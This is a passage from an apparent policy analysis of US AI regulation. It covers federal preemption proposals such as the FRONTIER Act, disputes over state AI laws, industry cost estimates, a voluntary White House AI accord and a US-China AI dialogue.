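Political pressure does not always work. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, asked for a veto.

These cases suggest that governments readily copy rules that large companies can already meet. They provide little evidence about whether a strict limit on catastrophic risk would spread, because no American state has yet put one into force. They also suggest that repeal may be a greater danger than relocation. In the model, the strict rule's benefit would rise from 0.30 to 0.40 if it spread to half of the development it does not cover. If opponents instead weakened it until it removed only a quarter of the risk, its benefit would fall to 0.15, below that of the weak shared rule.

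### Federal ceilings and floors

The United States faces the same choice at home. Congress can override state laws, a power called preemption, and must decide whether a federal standard should stop states from setting stricter rules or serve only as a minimum.

| Proposal | Effect on state laws | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in the 2025 budget bill | Would have stopped states from regulating AI | Ten years | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
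| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Would have blocked laws specifically on developing AI models | Three years | The sponsors split it into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Would block new duties on developers in three areas | No end date in the preemption section | Pending in the House |
| FRONTIER Act outline, November 2026 | Would let more protective laws stand | Full text unreleased by 29 November | Obernolte had not agreed to it |

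Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls the Senate vote a clear rejection of the moratorium but finds that pressure to centralise authority has continued. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that a president cannot abolish state laws by executive order, which is why the wording of a federal statute matters so much.

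Critics objected to the June draft even though it had a time limit. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes ARI's president, Brad Carson, as saying the draft would turn the existing floor of state laws into a federal ceiling. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also opposed it, warning that technology companies would use the clause in court against other state laws.

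### What the July ceiling would block

Section 9 of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, would bar "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect children, regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, and set rules for their own purchases.

The word "new" is unclear. California could argue that SB 53 is not new because it took effect in January 2026. But Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kinds of law the section was aimed at. The section also bans enforcing laws as well as adopting them, which supports the reading that it covers laws already in effect.

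Read literally, section 9 would stop states from requiring a developer to publish its safety framework, but it might let them ban any model that gives experts substantial help with a biological weapon, because such a ban is not a disclosure, audit or reporting duty. A state would struggle to enforce the ban, since it could not require outside testing, certification or published results. A developer would also argue that the ban conflicted with the federal law as a whole.

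The clause could also create a gap in incident reporting. It covers incidents involving "an AI model" and sets no minimum size for a developer, but the bill's own reporting duty applies only to frontier developers. A state might be unable to require a smaller developer to report a serious incident, even though federal law would not require a report either. However, a court might read the clause more narrowly because the heading says "frontier AI".

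The November outline would avoid many of these problems by letting stricter state laws stand, but someone would have to decide which laws are stricter. Utah's failed bill would have given developers 15 days to report an incident, while the FRONTIER Act gives them 72 hours. But Utah's bill would also have let whistleblowers sue, and the July version of the federal bill has no similar protection. Congress should specify whether courts must compare whole laws or individual duties. If they compare individual duties, a state could keep its whistleblower rule without weakening the federal deadline.

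### The cost of many rulebooks

Companies that operate nationally object to complying with up to fifty different laws. Keith reports that Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal information they can use to do it. Schruers also worried that states would define AI products differently and that small businesses would withdraw from some states.

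CCIA estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. The figure assumes a ten-year pause on state and local AI rules, according to S&P Global (2025). About $561 billion would come from extra tax revenue, because CCIA expects companies to adopt AI faster and become more productive. Most of the rest would come from cheaper government purchases, because CCIA assumes competition would make suppliers pass on their savings.

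The result depends heavily on these assumptions. CCIA's chief economist, Wagener, put the total at up to $269 billion in another estimate for the group, less than half as much, even though he expected larger savings on purchases. CCIA also has an interest in the result because it lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, as CFO Dive notes. Even if the $600 billion figure is right, it is an estimate of the effect of pausing state AI rules in general, not of the FRONTIER Act's ceiling, which covers three kinds of duty on AI developers.

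State legislators reply that Congress has not provided an alternative. New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* argues that the choice is between state laws and almost no lasting federal AI law. It also rejects the claim that regulation would let China win, since China has more national AI regulation than the United States and has still been catching up. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, calls states "laboratories of democracy" and says that three years is "a lifetime in AI". But he accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

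The industry's own argument weakens the safety case for a federal ceiling. Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, says that the most restrictive state law effectively binds national businesses. If so, one strict state law already covers most American frontier development. A weaker federal ceiling would then loosen the rules without covering much more development, so its main benefit would be lower compliance costs. Frontier developers can also bear those costs more easily than small businesses can.

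A federal law could still improve safety in ways that state laws cannot. Federal officials can see classified intelligence and negotiate with other countries, and the FRONTIER Act would let them stop a dangerous model nationwide. None of this requires limiting how strict state laws can be. If a developer cannot obey both a state and a federal law, courts already apply the federal one. Congress could reduce duplicate paperwork by making states accept the federal report and ask only for anything else their own laws require.

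The incoming Democratic majorities in Congress may prefer a federal minimum that states can exceed, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) points out that the scope and timing of any law are uncertain because the president is from the other party. The Trump administration has asked for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, so the president might veto a bill that leaves stricter state laws in force.

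### The White House accord and talks with China

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) lists internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee among the companies' promises. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that it is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

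The accord covers much of American frontier development, but how much risk it removes depends on what the auditors check. If they check only whether a company follows its own rules, the accord will have the same weakness as a disclosure law. Congress could strengthen the accord by requiring the promised audits and setting the level of safety that auditors must check for. Congress would also have to extend these requirements to developers that did not sign.

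Four days earlier, after Trump's summit with President Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the next exchange was due by November. China calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The announcement commits the two governments to talk but does not require any developer to test a model, add a safeguard or delay a release.

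In the model, the dialogue could lead to a rule with very high coverage, but it has almost no benefit now because it sets no standard. The two governments would find it difficult to agree on a common safety limit, since each would want to check the other's models without revealing its own. Incident reporting would be easier to start with. They could define which losses of control they must report to each other and set a deadline, such as the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours. Each could then warn its own developers about a failure before they repeated it.
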